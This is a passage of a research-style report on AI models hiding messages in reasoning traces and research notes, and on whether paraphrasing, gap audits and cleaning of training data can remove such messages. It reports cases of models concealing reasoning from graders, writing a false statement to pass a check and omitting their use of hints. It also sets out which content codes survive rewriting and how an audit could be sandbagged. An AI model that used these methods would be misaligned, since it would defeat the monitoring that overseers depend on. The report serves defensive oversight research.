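Anthropic repeated the distillation test on Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model announced in April 2026. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), reports that students trained on original and paraphrased traces scored between 86.4 and 86.6 per cent on maths. Students trained on empty traces scored 16.3 per cent. By Roger's method, a gap of 0.2 points would limit the value of any hidden content to about 1 of the 70 points that reasoning added. Random variation could easily be larger than the gap, but these results show no sign that the stronger model relied more on a code.

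The evidence so far suggests that deployed models do not hide reasoning in this way unprompted. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed it in a production model. They suggest three possible reasons: training has given models little incentive to do it, models have too little control over their own reasoning traces, or the skill is hard to learn.

However, a trace can also mislead without any code, by leaving something out. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints about the answers to test questions and found that it sometimes did not mention using them when it explained its reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview considered how to keep a grader from noticing its actions but wrote none of this in its trace. Anthropic found this out only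 by examining the model's internal activity.

In a similar case from the system card summary, the model was told not to use macros in a piece of work. It used them anyway and, to satisfy an automated check, added a line to its code stating that it had not. A good paraphraser would have preserved that false statement and could not have restored reasoning the model never wrote down.

Later documents from Anthropic are a little less reassuring about concealment in general. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that these may be stronger than the company believes. The later *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports "somewhat stronger covert capabilities" than in earlier models, but maintains that this does not raise the overall risk. Covert capabilities include many ways of concealing actions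 from oversight, so the change need not involve hidden messages. The November card for Mythos 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes sections on evasive abilities and on how well the model can control its reasoning trace.

### From maths problems to research notes

Roger chose maths because written reasoning helps a lot there and because developers train models on it heavily. If ordinary training tended to produce a private shorthand, maths would be one of the most likely places to find it. The null result therefore makes it less likely that an AI researcher's notes are full of such shorthand. It also suggests that a lab could reword those notes without losing much that later sessions need, provided the paraphraser keeps the facts.

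The test provides much less evidence about deliberate messages, because it detects hidden content only if that content helps the student solve maths problems. Removing a message about an unrelated aim from a trace would leave the maths score unchanged. A model also wouldn't need to encode its reasoning to leave something for a later session. It would only need to hide a message, which is easier.

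*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that models could not hide short messages from a monitor under standard conditions, but could when they had an unmonitored place to think and were able to agree on a code. An AI research project that gives its agents private working files and months of shared history might provide both conditions.

The test also misses signals carried by the content, since a faithful paraphrase keeps them. Roger was more worried about reasoning encoded in meaning than in layout, though he guessed that current models used equally little of both. One of his readers suggested that a model might also use respectable-sounding reasons to justify an answer it was already inclined to give. In a research note this would be covert framing, and a student model trained on the paraphrase could learn the same slant.

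A laboratory could run a version of Roger's test on its own archive by giving some new sessions the original notes and others the paraphrased notes, then comparing how well their research goes. Even the whole shared forum seemed to make only about 6 points' difference in Chen and colleagues' project, so detecting a difference of 1 or 2 points from rewording would take many repeated projects. A large difference would need further investigation too, because the paraphraser might have removed a hidden code or only dropped a setting that the next session needed.

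## Codes carried by meaning: a 2026 test of a mild and an aggressive paraphraser

Comparing original and paraphrased notes can reveal a code only if the paraphraser breaks it, and some codes are likely to survive any faithful rewrite. Suppose the intended reader recovers a hidden message from a note's meaning and ignores its wording. If the rewrite preserves the meaning exactly, the reader recovers the same message. To remove the message, the paraphraser would have to change the meaning, which its operators have told it not to do.

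In symbols, let m(t) be the meaning of a text t, P(t) its paraphrase, and D the rule that turns a meaning into a hidden message. Then

if m(P(t)) = m(t), it follows that D(m(P(t))) = D(m(t)).

A better paraphraser preserves more of the meaning, and therefore more of any message that the meaning carries. Thorough rewording does remove surface signals, as Dimgba and Williams found with synonyms.

The argument assumes that the message depends only on meaning and that the rewrite keeps all of that meaning. The first assumption is true of a content signal by definition, although the line between meaning and wording isn't sharp. For example, "failed" is harsher than "did not improve", and a paraphraser that tries to preserve tone may keep the difference. Experiments so far suggest that the second assumption is false, because real paraphrasers lose some of the meaning.

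### Meaning lost in rewriting

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three commercial models 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each essay. Even when asked only to make minimal edits or correct the grammar, the models often changed what the essay argued. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and a model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

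All three models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars, while students who revised their own essays made smaller changes in various directions. Because the models were given feedback for improving the essays, the task was not quite paraphrasing. The researchers also measured much of the change with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning but are also affected by its wording. The altered conclusions are stronger evidence that the models changed the essays' meaning.

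Other rewriting tasks produce similar losses. In *CLEAR* (2025), models asked to improve short arguments shortened them by about 5 to 37 per cent on average and shifted their sentiment. *PARSE* (2026) describes a system for cleaning documents before AI agents use them. In one of its examples, a paraphrase of a sentence from a company's annual report mentions only "substantial revenue growth", without a figure. The system therefore extracts numbers and causal claims before it rewrites a document, then checks that the new version still contains them. A general similarity score cannot replace this check because, as Dimgba and Williams caution, it does not establish that every fact is still there.

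So the assumption that paraphrasers keep all the meaning is false, but this doesn't make paraphrasing a good defence against content signals. Paraphrasing removes a message only if it changes the part of the meaning that carries it. If the paraphraser makes every note a little more positive, for example, a reader can still tell the more positive notes from the less positive ones.

### Six codes in loan summaries

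Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (February 2026, revised April 2026) tested the argument on several kinds of code in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. A model summarised invented loan applications from English and Welsh applicants, and a reader who saw only the summaries had to accept or reject each application.

The researchers set up the data so that the right decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The applicants' finances pointed to the right decision only about 70 per cent of the time. To do better, a reader had to know an applicant's nationality, which the summaries never stated.

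The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to hide the nationality in a summary using a code and to make decisions from summaries that contained the code. They taught six codes, each separately. Four were surface signals, two using layout and two using wording.

The other two were content signals. In one, the summaries of English applications kept to the facts provided, while those of Welsh applications were sceptical memos that raised matters the application didn't mention, such as credit history or collateral. In the other, the summaries treated the applicant's education and occupation as strengths for one nationality and as concerns for the other.

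The same base model, without this training, then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each code under two sets of instructions. It had to preserve the content under both. Under the mild set, which the researchers adapted from the one Roger had used on Claude's reasoning, it also had to keep the structure and all the details and use standard phrases. In the aggressive set, the researchers warned the model that the text might contain hidden information and told it to choose its own words, sentence breaks and formatting.

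The table gives the share of correct decisions by the reader trained on each code. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Type of code | What carried the nationality | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (structural) | Capitals in headings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Layout (structural) | Style of list | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Wording (syntactic) | Word used for work | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
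| Wording (syntactic) | Active or passive sentences | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Content (semantic) | Whether the summary raised unsupported concerns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Content (semantic) | Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both content codes survived almost untouched, even though the aggressive paraphraser changed much of the wording. In its paraphrases, 68 per cent of adjacent word pairs were new for one code and 83 per cent for the other.

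However, each summary hid only one bit. By the capacity formula from the 2023 experiment, a one-bit message that the reader gets right 95 per cent of the time still carries about 0.7 bits, which is consistent with the 2023 ceiling of roughly 3 bits per kilobyte. The new result shows that paraphrasing removes little of a content signal, but it leaves open how much such a signal can carry. At one bit per note, an archive of 10,000 notes would hold a little over a kilobyte of hidden data. An author could hide more by using several features of the content at once.

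The mild paraphraser also did badly on the surface codes, fully removing only the one based on active and passive sentences. It left the capitals in the headings alone, as one might expect, since it was told to keep the structure. It was supposed to number every list, but in the published examples it numbered some and kept the original dashes in others. Ordinary software is more dependable for this kind of tidying. In Dimgba and Williams's experiment, a simple cleaning program removed every message hidden in invisible characters, though it did nothing to those hidden in words.

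After aggressive paraphrasing, the reader of the code based on the word for work was right only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A reader that knew this could reverse every decision and be right 62 per cent of the time. The paraphraser had partly translated the code instead of erasing it, as one of Roger's readers had feared might happen with Claude's reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues argue that such failures make the distillation test on Claude hard to interpret, whichever way it comes out. Their findings weaken Roger's null result, but not by much. He used a different paraphraser, and maths gives a writer fewer choices of content than a loan summary does. Even in maths, though, the choice of which approach to try first could carry a signal. The loan codes were also unusually clean because the researchers taught them from explicit examples. A code that arose by accident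 in training might be noisier and easier to disrupt.

A research note is more like a loan summary than a maths solution, because its author decides which concerns to raise and whether to describe a small gain as encouraging or doubtful. Readers expect these judgements to vary, so a code hidden in them would not stand out.

### What the aggressive paraphraser damaged

For each code, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 summaries with their paraphrases. It judged that 97 per cent of the mild paraphrases had preserved the content, but only 84 per cent of the aggressive ones. The true share for the aggressive paraphrases is probably higher, because in some of the published examples that the model marked as degraded, little had changed except that dollar amounts were written out in words.

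Other errors were serious. One paraphrase turned an applicant's yearly expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses, making them twelve times too high. It still gave the correct yearly surplus, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction. Another changed 12 years in a job to "a decade and a half". A third replaced expenses of $71,190 and an income of $50,671 with only a statement that costs exceeded earnings. Another paraphrase broke off mid-sentence and lost the whole section on employment.

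To test whether such errors affected decisions, the researchers gave a reader trained on ordinary summaries the originals and paraphrases of 2,000 summaries with no code in them. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered the reader's overall accuracy only from 69 to 66 per cent. But its accuracy fell from 67 to 59 per cent on applicants it should have rejected, and rose from 71 to 74 per cent on those it should have accepted. Each figure has a sampling error of up to 2 points, so the 8-point fall is unlikely to be chance, though the 3-point rise could be.

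If half the applicants deserve a loan, these figures mean the reader accepted 52 per cent of all applicants before the rewrite and 57.5 per cent after it. The researchers attribute the increase to vague language and lost details, which removed negative signals, such as high expenses, that would have led to a rejection.

The same thing could happen to an honest research note. A paraphraser might change "fell by about 1 point in 2 runs" to "results varied", which would make the method look better than its author had reported. A content code could still survive intact, as both codes did in this experiment. Each was spread across the whole summary, so losing a few figures did little to hide it.

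### Comparing an informed reader with an uninformed one

Anwar and colleagues compare two readers. The informed reader may know the code, and is often a copy of the model that wrote the text. The uninformed reader is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. The comparison is meant to show whether a drop in the informed reader's accuracy happened because the paraphraser removed the code or because it damaged the facts.

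A reader's gain is its score with the text minus its score without it. The *steganographic gap* is the informed reader's gain minus the uninformed reader's gain:

gap = G(informed) − G(uninformed).

Dividing the gap by the informed reader's gain gives the normalised gap, which has a maximum of 1.

Suppose the task is to predict which of two training methods will do better in a repeat experiment, and both readers are right half the time without the note. With the note, the informed reader is right 80 per cent of the time and the uninformed reader 62 per cent. Their gains are 30 and 12 points, so the gap is 18 points and the normalised gap is 18/30, or 0.6. The laboratory can therefore tell, without finding the code, that 60 per cent of the note's value to the informed reader was unavailable to the uninformed one.

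Subtracting the score without the text matters because the readers may start from different levels. In one of the researchers' tests on uncoded reasoning, a smaller uninformed model did worse on its own than the larger model that had written the text, so it gained more from the text and the gap was negative.

Before paraphrasing, the gaps for the six loan codes ranged from 27 to 52 points. After aggressive paraphrasing, the gap for the code based on unsupported concerns fell only from 48 to 42 points, and the gap for the code based on favourable or unfavourable readings rose from 28 to 30. The gaps for the two layout codes fell to 13 and 8 points, and those for the two wording codes became negative. A laboratory with these numbers would know which codes the paraphraser had failed to remove.

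A large gap can also have an innocent cause. The code based on capitals in headings had the largest gap, partly because its summaries were longer and more analytical than those the uninformed reader had trained on. When that reader first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. The same step did not help with the unsupported concerns, which seem to have misled the uninformed reader, while the informed reader could ignore them.

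The gap also does not detect slant that affects every reader. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to write positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones, after reversing which group got the loans. This model and an ordinary model both predicted the loan decision correctly about 88 per cent of the time. The tone helped any capable reader, so there was no positive gap. Covert framing usually works this way, and an audit based on the gap would miss it.

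### Auditing an archive

A laboratory could apply the method to a persistent record by sampling notes, choosing questions with known answers, and putting those questions to a copy of the model that wrote the notes and to an uninformed model. It could then repeat the test with paraphrased notes to see whether the gap between the two models closes. Anwar and colleagues tried the method on reasoning traces and loan summaries, so its accuracy on research notes is unknown.

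To use this method, operators must be able to give the same text to both readers, score the responses without risking real harm, and run the test long enough for any hidden information to affect the result. Giving both readers the same text is easy with stored notes, and safe scoring is feasible if the readers only propose experiments or run them in an isolated environment.

The third is difficult because a note may be meant for a reader months later, in circumstances the laboratory cannot reproduce. Anwar and colleagues prove that a hidden message can be useless, even to the informed reader, until some further information arrives. The gap is then zero during the audit and positive once that information is available. The missing information could be whether the reader is being tested.

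The choice of questions matters just as much. In one test, the researchers scrambled the words of maths solutions but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were enough, but it was large when the task was to tell whether the author had mentioned being evaluated. Auditors who ask only which training method works best could likewise miss a message about how the laboratory monitors its agents.

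The paper proves that for any finite list of questions, some message will leave every gap on the list at zero and still help an informed reader with a question that isn't on it. Adding questions never weakens the audit, though, and any message that escapes must be useless for every task the auditors included. A single bit can produce a large gap if it changes an important decision, while even a long message produces none if it has no bearing on the task.

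A suitable uninformed reader may also be hard to find. A reader much weaker than the author will miss things that nobody has hidden, and the gap will raise a false alarm. A reader from the same family of models as the author may be able to read the code. In one experiment, the author was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in a cipher, and uninformed readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, although stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference.

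Finally, an informed reader that detects the audit can do badly on purpose and so hide the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than in an ordinary test, because the model would have to match the performance of a reader it can't see. They suggest using several uninformed readers and keeping their identities secret. Hiding the gap is somewhat easier in an archive, since a model can ignore an old note without seeming to behave strangely.

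### Telling the paraphraser what to flatten

Operators who know which feature carries a code can ask for a more specific rewrite. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested this on one feature, one dataset and three models. Telling the paraphraser which feature to flatten cut the share of messages recovered intact by 58 to 72 percentage points, but did not stop the leak entirely.

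A paraphraser can also learn to replace a code with plain words. Anwar and colleagues used a simple task in which a model kept track of a coin with code words for heads and tails. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answers right left the code words in place. The researchers rewarded a second paraphraser for shrinking the gap between the informed and uninformed readers, and penalised it whenever the informed reader's answer changed. It learned to write "heads" and "tails", which the uninformed reader could also follow, and the gap almost disappeared.

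This would be attractive for a research archive, because a monitor can read and act on a message in plain English. But the training required a model that already used the code and a task that depended on it, and a laboratory that only suspects a code has neither.

The operators would have to know, or correctly guess, which feature carries the message. They could try several paraphrasers that each remove variation in a different feature, and see which one closes the gap between the informed and uninformed readers. A rewrite that damages the text can also close the gap by stopping the informed reader from using it, so they would need to check that the uninformed reader still did as well as before. They would have to repeat the search whenever the author might have switched to another feature.

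They would then need to know what else the feature does. Suppose the code lies in which limitations a note mentions. To remove the code, the paraphraser could delete all the limitations or give every note the same standard list. Either way, the honest note's remark about the shared machine would disappear or be lost among warnings that don't apply. The paraphraser cannot supply a limitation that a note omits, so it can only make the notes alike by making them less informative.

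Even a little freedom to choose which facts to report lets an author hide a good deal of information. Suppose an experiment produces ten findings and any five would make an acceptable summary. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, so the choice can carry almost 8 bits in a single note, and a faithful paraphraser would preserve all 252 possibilities. The operators could remove this choice by requiring every note to report all ten findings, but they would have to set that requirement before the author writes the note.

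## When rewritten notes become training data: traits passed on by faithful paraphrases

In the experiments described so far, any hidden content came from the author of a text, and the paraphraser either removed it or let it through. A paraphraser can also add hidden content of its own. If developers train a new model on rewritten notes, the new model may pick up traits of the paraphraser, even if every note is accurate.

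### A love of owls passed on through numbers

*Subliminal learning* happens when a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from training text that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They told a model in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model (trained it a little further) on the lists, without the owl prompt. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

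The lists contained nothing about owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual filter, which discards any answer containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. They also fine-tuned some teachers to misbehave in a broad range of situations, and the students learned this from numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

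A rigid format did not keep the trait out, because the teacher could still choose the numbers. In a research template, most numbers should come from the experiment, so the author has much less to choose.

The effect depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. A *base model* is the network produced by the first and longest stage of training, and developers often build several products from one base. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A rough explanation is that the owl prompt shifts many of the teacher's internal quantities at once, including some that affect its choice of digits. If the student has the same internals, the easiest way for it to imitate those digits may be to make the same shift, which also produces the preference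 for owls. A model with different internals would learn the digits some other way.

### Faithful paraphrases from a dolphin lover

Lists of numbers are a poor stand-in for research notes because they have no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve. Gisler and colleagues came closer by having the teacher paraphrase ordinary sentences. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. In the system prompt, they told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, thought about it all the time and should imbue its answers with that love. But in the paraphrasing instruction, they told it to produce a faithful version and said, "You are a lens, not a filter".

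Another company's model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, supplied 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one describing how microscopes magnify small objects. The teacher paraphrased each one 15 or 16 times. A second OpenAI model scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any paraphrase with a suspicious keyword. For dolphins, the list included "ocean", "swim" and "dive" as well as the obvious names. As a check on the filter, a third model rescored a sample and rejected about 2 per cent of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. The published rejects are mostly clumsy writing, such as "pill pill organizers", with no hint of an animal.

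Each student trained on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases, going through them ten times, and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on paraphrases that the same model wrote without a system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal.

| Animal | Before training | After neutral paraphrases | After paraphrases by a teacher that loved the animal | Effect of the teacher's preference, in points |
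|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 |
| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

Only the dolphin and the eagle show a large effect, and the result for the owl could be chance. The researchers tested dogs and flies in an earlier draft and found no clear effect. The neutral paraphrases were a necessary control because they raised the preference for eagles by about 5 points by themselves.

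The exact sizes are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers calculated their margins of error from differences between questions, not from repeated runs of the whole experiment. In Nief and colleagues' work with number lists, regenerating the data with a different random seed made much more difference than retraining the student. But the basic finding has held up in another model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

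Gisler and colleagues then tried sentences that contradicted the teacher's preference. A teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences disparaging them, including one that called them vicious bullies. Students trained on these paraphrases still showed a stronger preference for dolphins, 18.1 points above the neutral control. The same test with eagles showed a 12.8-point increase. Neutral paraphrases of the disparaging sentences had no clear effect on either preference, so frequent mentions of the animal alone don't explain the increases.

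The teacher occasionally softened or reversed an attack. For example, it turned a claim that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets" into a recommendation to redirect funds towards dolphins. Seven such cases turned up for dolphins, or 0.3 per cent of the accepted paraphrases checked, which is probably too few to explain the result. No humans checked the paraphrases, however, and the researchers cannot rule out subtler differences in meaning.

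### A clean note, a biased paraphraser

The students' preference for dolphins came from the teacher's rewriting, since the original sentences gave them no reason to have it. A laboratory that paraphrases its archive to remove hidden content could therefore add hidden content instead, and if one paraphraser rewrites every note, its habits of wording will appear throughout the archive.

The usual quality checks would not catch this, because they compare the facts in the two versions, and here the facts match. The trait seems to be a surface signal, since the meaning stays the same, but unlike the codes in earlier experiments, it does not have to be put there on purpose. The paraphraser does not need to recognise a code, plan anything or even have information that developers will train on its output.

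This weakens the argument that a paraphraser can be trusted because it is less capable than the author. A model too weak to copy a code can still have traits of its own, and GPT-4.1 nano is a weak model. The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not reveal such a trait, because it compared the students' maths scores and not their preferences.

Gisler and colleagues think traits more serious than a fondness for dolphins could plausibly pass through paraphrases too, given the earlier results with numbers, but they did not test any. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to transfer misaligned behaviour between small open models and could not do it reliably.

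Dubiński and colleagues had more success with complicated traits. They made a teacher cheat in a computer chess game that it could win only by cheating, then had it produce number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. But the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words or digits at each step. These probabilities hold much more information than the finished text, which is normally all that an archive of notes keeps.

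Another of their experiments is closer to what an archive would allow. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, with anything about counting or spelling filtered out. A student trained only on the text of these answers improved from 27 to 60 per cent at counting letters. In a control run, answers from an untrained teacher brought no improvement, so text alone can evidently pass on a skill as well as a preference for an animal.

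### Which model should do the rewriting

The risk of subliminal learning depends on how closely the paraphraser is related to the student, the model that later trains on the notes. Operators might already choose a paraphraser from a different model family than the author's, to make it less likely that the paraphraser can read the author's codes, but that doesn't ensure that it differs from the student. For example, if a laboratory uses an old version of its own model to rewrite another company's notes and then trains its next version on them, the paraphraser is unlike the author but possibly very similar to the student.

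Models with the same brand name can differ widely in how readily they pick up a teacher's traits. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, started from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to which other researchers had given various complex traits, and trained other Llama models on their answers to general questions. When asked directly, students with the same 70-billion-parameter base described the teacher's trait in up to 65 per cent of answers on average. Students with 8 billion parameters did so in only 18 per cent, despite sharing the Llama name and training on the same data. Using an earlier 70-billion-parameter release, which had the same base but different later training, lowered the figure only to 63 per cent. Two releases of one large model may therefore be a riskier pair than a large model and a smaller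 one from the same family.

Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's does not fully prevent transfer either. In another experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, a simple preference for an animal passed from a Qwen model to a Llama model. They suspect that such a preference crosses more easily because it is much simpler than the other traits, or because the student has only learned to bring up a particular word. Gisler and colleagues attribute some earlier reports of transfer between model families to associations with the trait that remained in the texts after filtering, which any model could learn from. Research on deliberately poisoned training sets has also found traits that cross between families and survive both filtering and paraphrasing.

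On this evidence, a laboratory should prefer a paraphraser that does not share a base model with any model likely to train on the archive. This is hard to guarantee for notes that will be kept for years, because the model that later trains on them may not exist yet, and companies do not always publish which of their models share a base.

### Can a clean paraphraser remove the trait?

Prasanna and colleagues tested a case where the model that writes the text is biased and the paraphraser is not. The teacher, a Qwen model with a system prompt that made it prefer a particular animal, wrote answers to chat questions and olympiad maths problems. The researchers filtered out all references to the animal. The student, a Llama model without that prompt, then paraphrased the answers and was trained on its own paraphrases.

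| What the student paraphrased | Answers naming the teacher's animal, % | Maths accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 77 |
| Only the questions | 22 | 78 |
| The answers, in chunks | 11 | 73 |
| The answers, each in one pass | 5 | 53 |

Rewriting whole answers nearly eliminated the preference, but it also lost much of what the student was supposed to learn. The paraphrases of long solutions were often much shorter than the originals, so some of the effect may come from discarding material. Rewriting in chunks kept most of the benefit for maths but left about a third of the preference. A laboratory would face the same trade-off if it wanted a new model to learn research skills from old notes.

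Each figure is an average over three animals, using one pair of models. The student model also did the paraphrasing, so the new text was in its own style. An unrelated clean paraphraser might do better or worse.

Rewording only the questions left the teacher's text untouched, which makes it a poor model for rewriting an archive. It isn't dependable anyway. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried it when teacher and student shared a base, and the trait still came through in many of their tests. They got better results by changing the training. Their method adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

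total loss = L(data) + λ(t) × D(original, student).

The first term measures how badly the student predicts the training text. D measures how far its predictions have moved from those of the original model, and λ is the weight of that penalty at time t. It stays at its maximum for the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Across five models, the penalty cut the average rise in preference from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points when the training text was maths reasoning. The average gain in maths accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although one model lost about 7 points of its gain.

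Prasanna and colleagues found an even simpler remedy. They trained the student on 1,000 examples 16 times over, instead of on 16,000 examples once, which reduced the preference from 34 to 2 per cent without making the student worse at maths. They don't know why this works, but guess that the student memorises particular wordings instead of learning the pattern behind them. A laboratory could use either remedy without rewriting its notes.

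### A dispute over how the trait gets through

How worried a laboratory should be depends partly on why transfer happens. Blank and colleagues argue that it mostly comes down to a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour towards a trait. They calculated the teacher's vector as

v = average of [activity with the trait prompt − activity with a neutral prompt].

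Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a shift in almost the same direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students still acquired the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

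This account also helps explain why results differed between animals. If adding an animal's vector does not change the model's stated preference, learning the vector will not change it either, and the four animals that failed the first test with Qwen did not transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They take this as a sign that the signal lies in quirks of the weights unrelated to meaning.

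A single vector seems to explain only part of what the student learned. For the letter-counting skill, the best vector Dubiński and colleagues could find raised accuracy to 49 per cent, well short of the student's 60. On a harder number-prediction task, a single vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust enough to matter much. They call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The effect depended heavily on the add-on's size, or rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while much smaller or larger add-ons weakened the effect. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

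Context mattered just as much. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 1 per cent under a prompt that called it Qwen. A developer who trains on old notes in one setting and deploys the model in another might see little effect. But some fine-tuning services use LoRA, and OpenAI does not publish the method behind the service that Gisler and colleagues used.

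A method from September 2026 suggests that the trait can be in the data even when the student shows no sign of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that best explains a set of training texts. Let p* be the teacher's probabilities for different answers under its real prompt, and pₛ the same model's probabilities under a candidate prompt s. The average error in predicting the teacher's answers is then

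L(s) = H(p*) + D(p*, pₛ).

H is the unpredictability of the answers and does not depend on the candidate prompt. D is the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. D is zero if the candidate is the teacher's prompt and, under mild conditions, only then, so in theory enough data identifies the teacher's prompt.

Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, so the researchers first searched for a string of numbers that works like a prompt. They then had the model put it into words and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. On number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal.

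The method also recovered the animal from lists that had barely changed a Llama student. The same lists did pass on the preference when the researchers either added 16 meaningless symbols to the student's system prompt or trained only the part of the model that turns words into numbers. This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, but the fragility seems to come from how the student learns, not from whether the text carries the trait. So a laboratory that trains one model on its archive and sees no change cannot conclude that the next model will be safe.

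Hu and colleagues' method could eventually be used to check an archive before training. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt, and it sometimes invents details. They also tested it only on data deliberately made to carry a trait, whereas research notes by many authors, rewritten over several years, may not fit any single prompt.

### Reading a record and training on it

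All the transfer in these experiments happened through training. Reading a note does not change a model's weights, and there is little evidence that a model can pick up a trait by reading text that seems unrelated to it. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, a model saw examples from the number lists, proposed prompts that might explain them, and received a score for each proposal. None of its 20 runs named the animal. Reading the examples may still have influenced the model, but the information was not easy to extract.

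For a record that later sessions only read, the main dangers are therefore still encoded messages and covert framing. Their influence lasts only while the note is in view, unless the reader copies it into new notes or acts on it. Once a trait is in the weights, however, it can affect sessions that never open the archive. Subliminal learning requires a receptive student and enough text, which an archive might not provide. The imagined archive of 10,000 notes has as many items as Gisler and colleagues' training set, and its notes are far longer than the single sentences in that set. But developers would probably mix the notes with other material, and Hu and colleagues found that transfer weakened as they replaced more of the teacher's lists with neutral ones.

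A laboratory can decide separately how to prepare notes for readers and whether to train on them. A paraphraser that shares a base model with the laboratory's next model may be acceptable for preparing notes for readers but a bad choice for producing training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the model that produced it for unwanted traits. For an archive, this would mean recording which model rewrote each note, so that developers can leave out notes whose paraphraser is too closely related to the model they are about to train. Testing the paraphraser is harder because the operators have to think of a trait before they can ask about it, and few would think to check for something like a preference for dolphins.

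## Slanted accounts: what research on spin in medical abstracts shows about rewriting

The faithful paraphrase of the learning-rate note kept its slant, but operators could also tell the rewriter to make each note neutral. The most useful evidence on whether this would work comes from medicine, where researchers have measured how much slanted reports mislead doctors, patients and language models.

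### What medicine calls spin

*Spin* is reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results warrant. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, describe it as a way to distort science "without actually lying". In this respect it closely resembles covert framing, although some of their examples are plainly false. They think it is almost impossible to tell whether an author meant to mislead, misunderstood the statistics or copied common practice. Archive operators would have the same trouble, but they could correct a slanted note without knowing why the author slanted it.

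The table gives the main forms that Boutron and Ravaud describe, with invented equivalents from AI research.

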